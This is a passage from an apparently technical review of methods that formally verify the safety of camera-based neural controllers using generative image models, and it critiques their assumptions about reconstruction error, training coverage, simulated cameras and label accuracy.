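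The method also trains the controller, starting from one that already performs well. It adds a loss that penalises fast growth of the verifier's bounds, first over short horizons and then over longer ones, and it trains more often on states that are hard to verify. On all four systems, these controllers had higher guaranteed safety probabilities than controllers trained with three existing methods for safe training, and they still performed well on average. One of those methods couldn't train a drone controller because it has to verify the controller over every possible image.

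This training makes the third premise less secure. The optimiser adjusts the controller until its actions on generated images are easy to bound, and the safety loss uses no real images. The performance loss counteracts this, but a check of the premise made before this training would be worthless afterwards.

The researchers tested their assumption on held-out images by searching for the latent value that best reproduces each one. The average squared error fell quickly as they increased the number of latent variables from 2 to 64. They rightly call these errors pessimistic, since a gradient search can miss the best value. But the assumption must hold for every image at every state, and the average error can be small while a few images are far off. The paper gives no value for $\varepsilon$ and doesn't mention a margin on the images when describing the verification runs. If the runs used none,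 the assumption would require the generator to reproduce every image exactly, which the measured errors rule out.

The training images also stop short of the safety limits. The taxiing images reach 10 m from the centreline, but the limit is 12.5 m. In CARLA the images reach 0.8 m and the limit is 1 m. If the proofs use these limits, a reachable set can count as safe even if it includes positions for which the generator had no training images. The drone's task is to avoid an obstacle, but its listed limits cover only height and tilt, so the guarantee apparently doesn't rule out a collision.

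### Simulated cameras

The recent papers are mostly open about the limits of their guarantees. Akinwande and colleagues state that their guarantees hold for the surrogate system, that they trained and evaluated their generators on simulated frames, and that no formal guarantee connects the surrogate to the camera. Geng and colleagues offer a guarantee for what they call the real system, but its camera images are drawings from the OpenAI Gym simulator. Only the model-town car has photographs. The researchers labelled the states of its 400 photographs by hand and also used these photographs to adapt the generator.

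Even within a simulator, generated images can differ a lot from the camera's. Akinwande and colleagues compared the released grey braking generator with new frames from CARLA and found a root-mean-square error of 0.19, where black is 0 and white is 1. The generator's training data are not public, so it may have learned from different roads or lighting. They also generated its images with all latent variables at zero, but the published latent box hardly extends beyond that central image, so the complete result for the grey problem depends on it. The controller might still brake the same way on both kinds of image.

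For a real runway, an airport would need photographs from the aircraft's own camera, taken in the conditions the proof should cover and labeled with accurate positions and headings. A position label that is wrong by 10 cm shifts the expected steering angle by 0.07°, about a fifth of the 0.33° spread within a cell. Near a cell's edge, the error can also put the image in the wrong cell, so the check uses the wrong range.
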